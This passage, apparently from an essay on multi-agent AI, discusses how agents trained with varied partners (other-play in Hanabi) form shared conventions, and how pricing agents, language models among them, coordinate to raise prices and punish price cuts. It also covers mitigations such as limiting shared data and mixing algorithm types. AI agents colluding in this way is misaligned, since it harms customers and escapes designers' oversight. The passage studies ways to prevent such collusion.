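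Training with varied partners could even make unwanted coordination easier. Other-play and off-belief learning both prepare agents to work with partners they haven't trained with. In Hanabi, separate runs of other-play repeatedly settled on using rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. A designer can detect a common convention like this more easily than a private code, but competing agents could also use it to coordinate with rivals they had never met.

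Limiting shared history makes retaliation harder, because a seller can't punish a price cut that it doesn't observe or remember. Giving one language model less data than the other reduced the price increase from 22% to 7%. But customers also need to see prices, and deleting an agent's records would not remove habits that several models acquired from similar training data. The mixed pairs in Keppo and colleagues' experiments suggest that using different types of algorithm may help with those habits.
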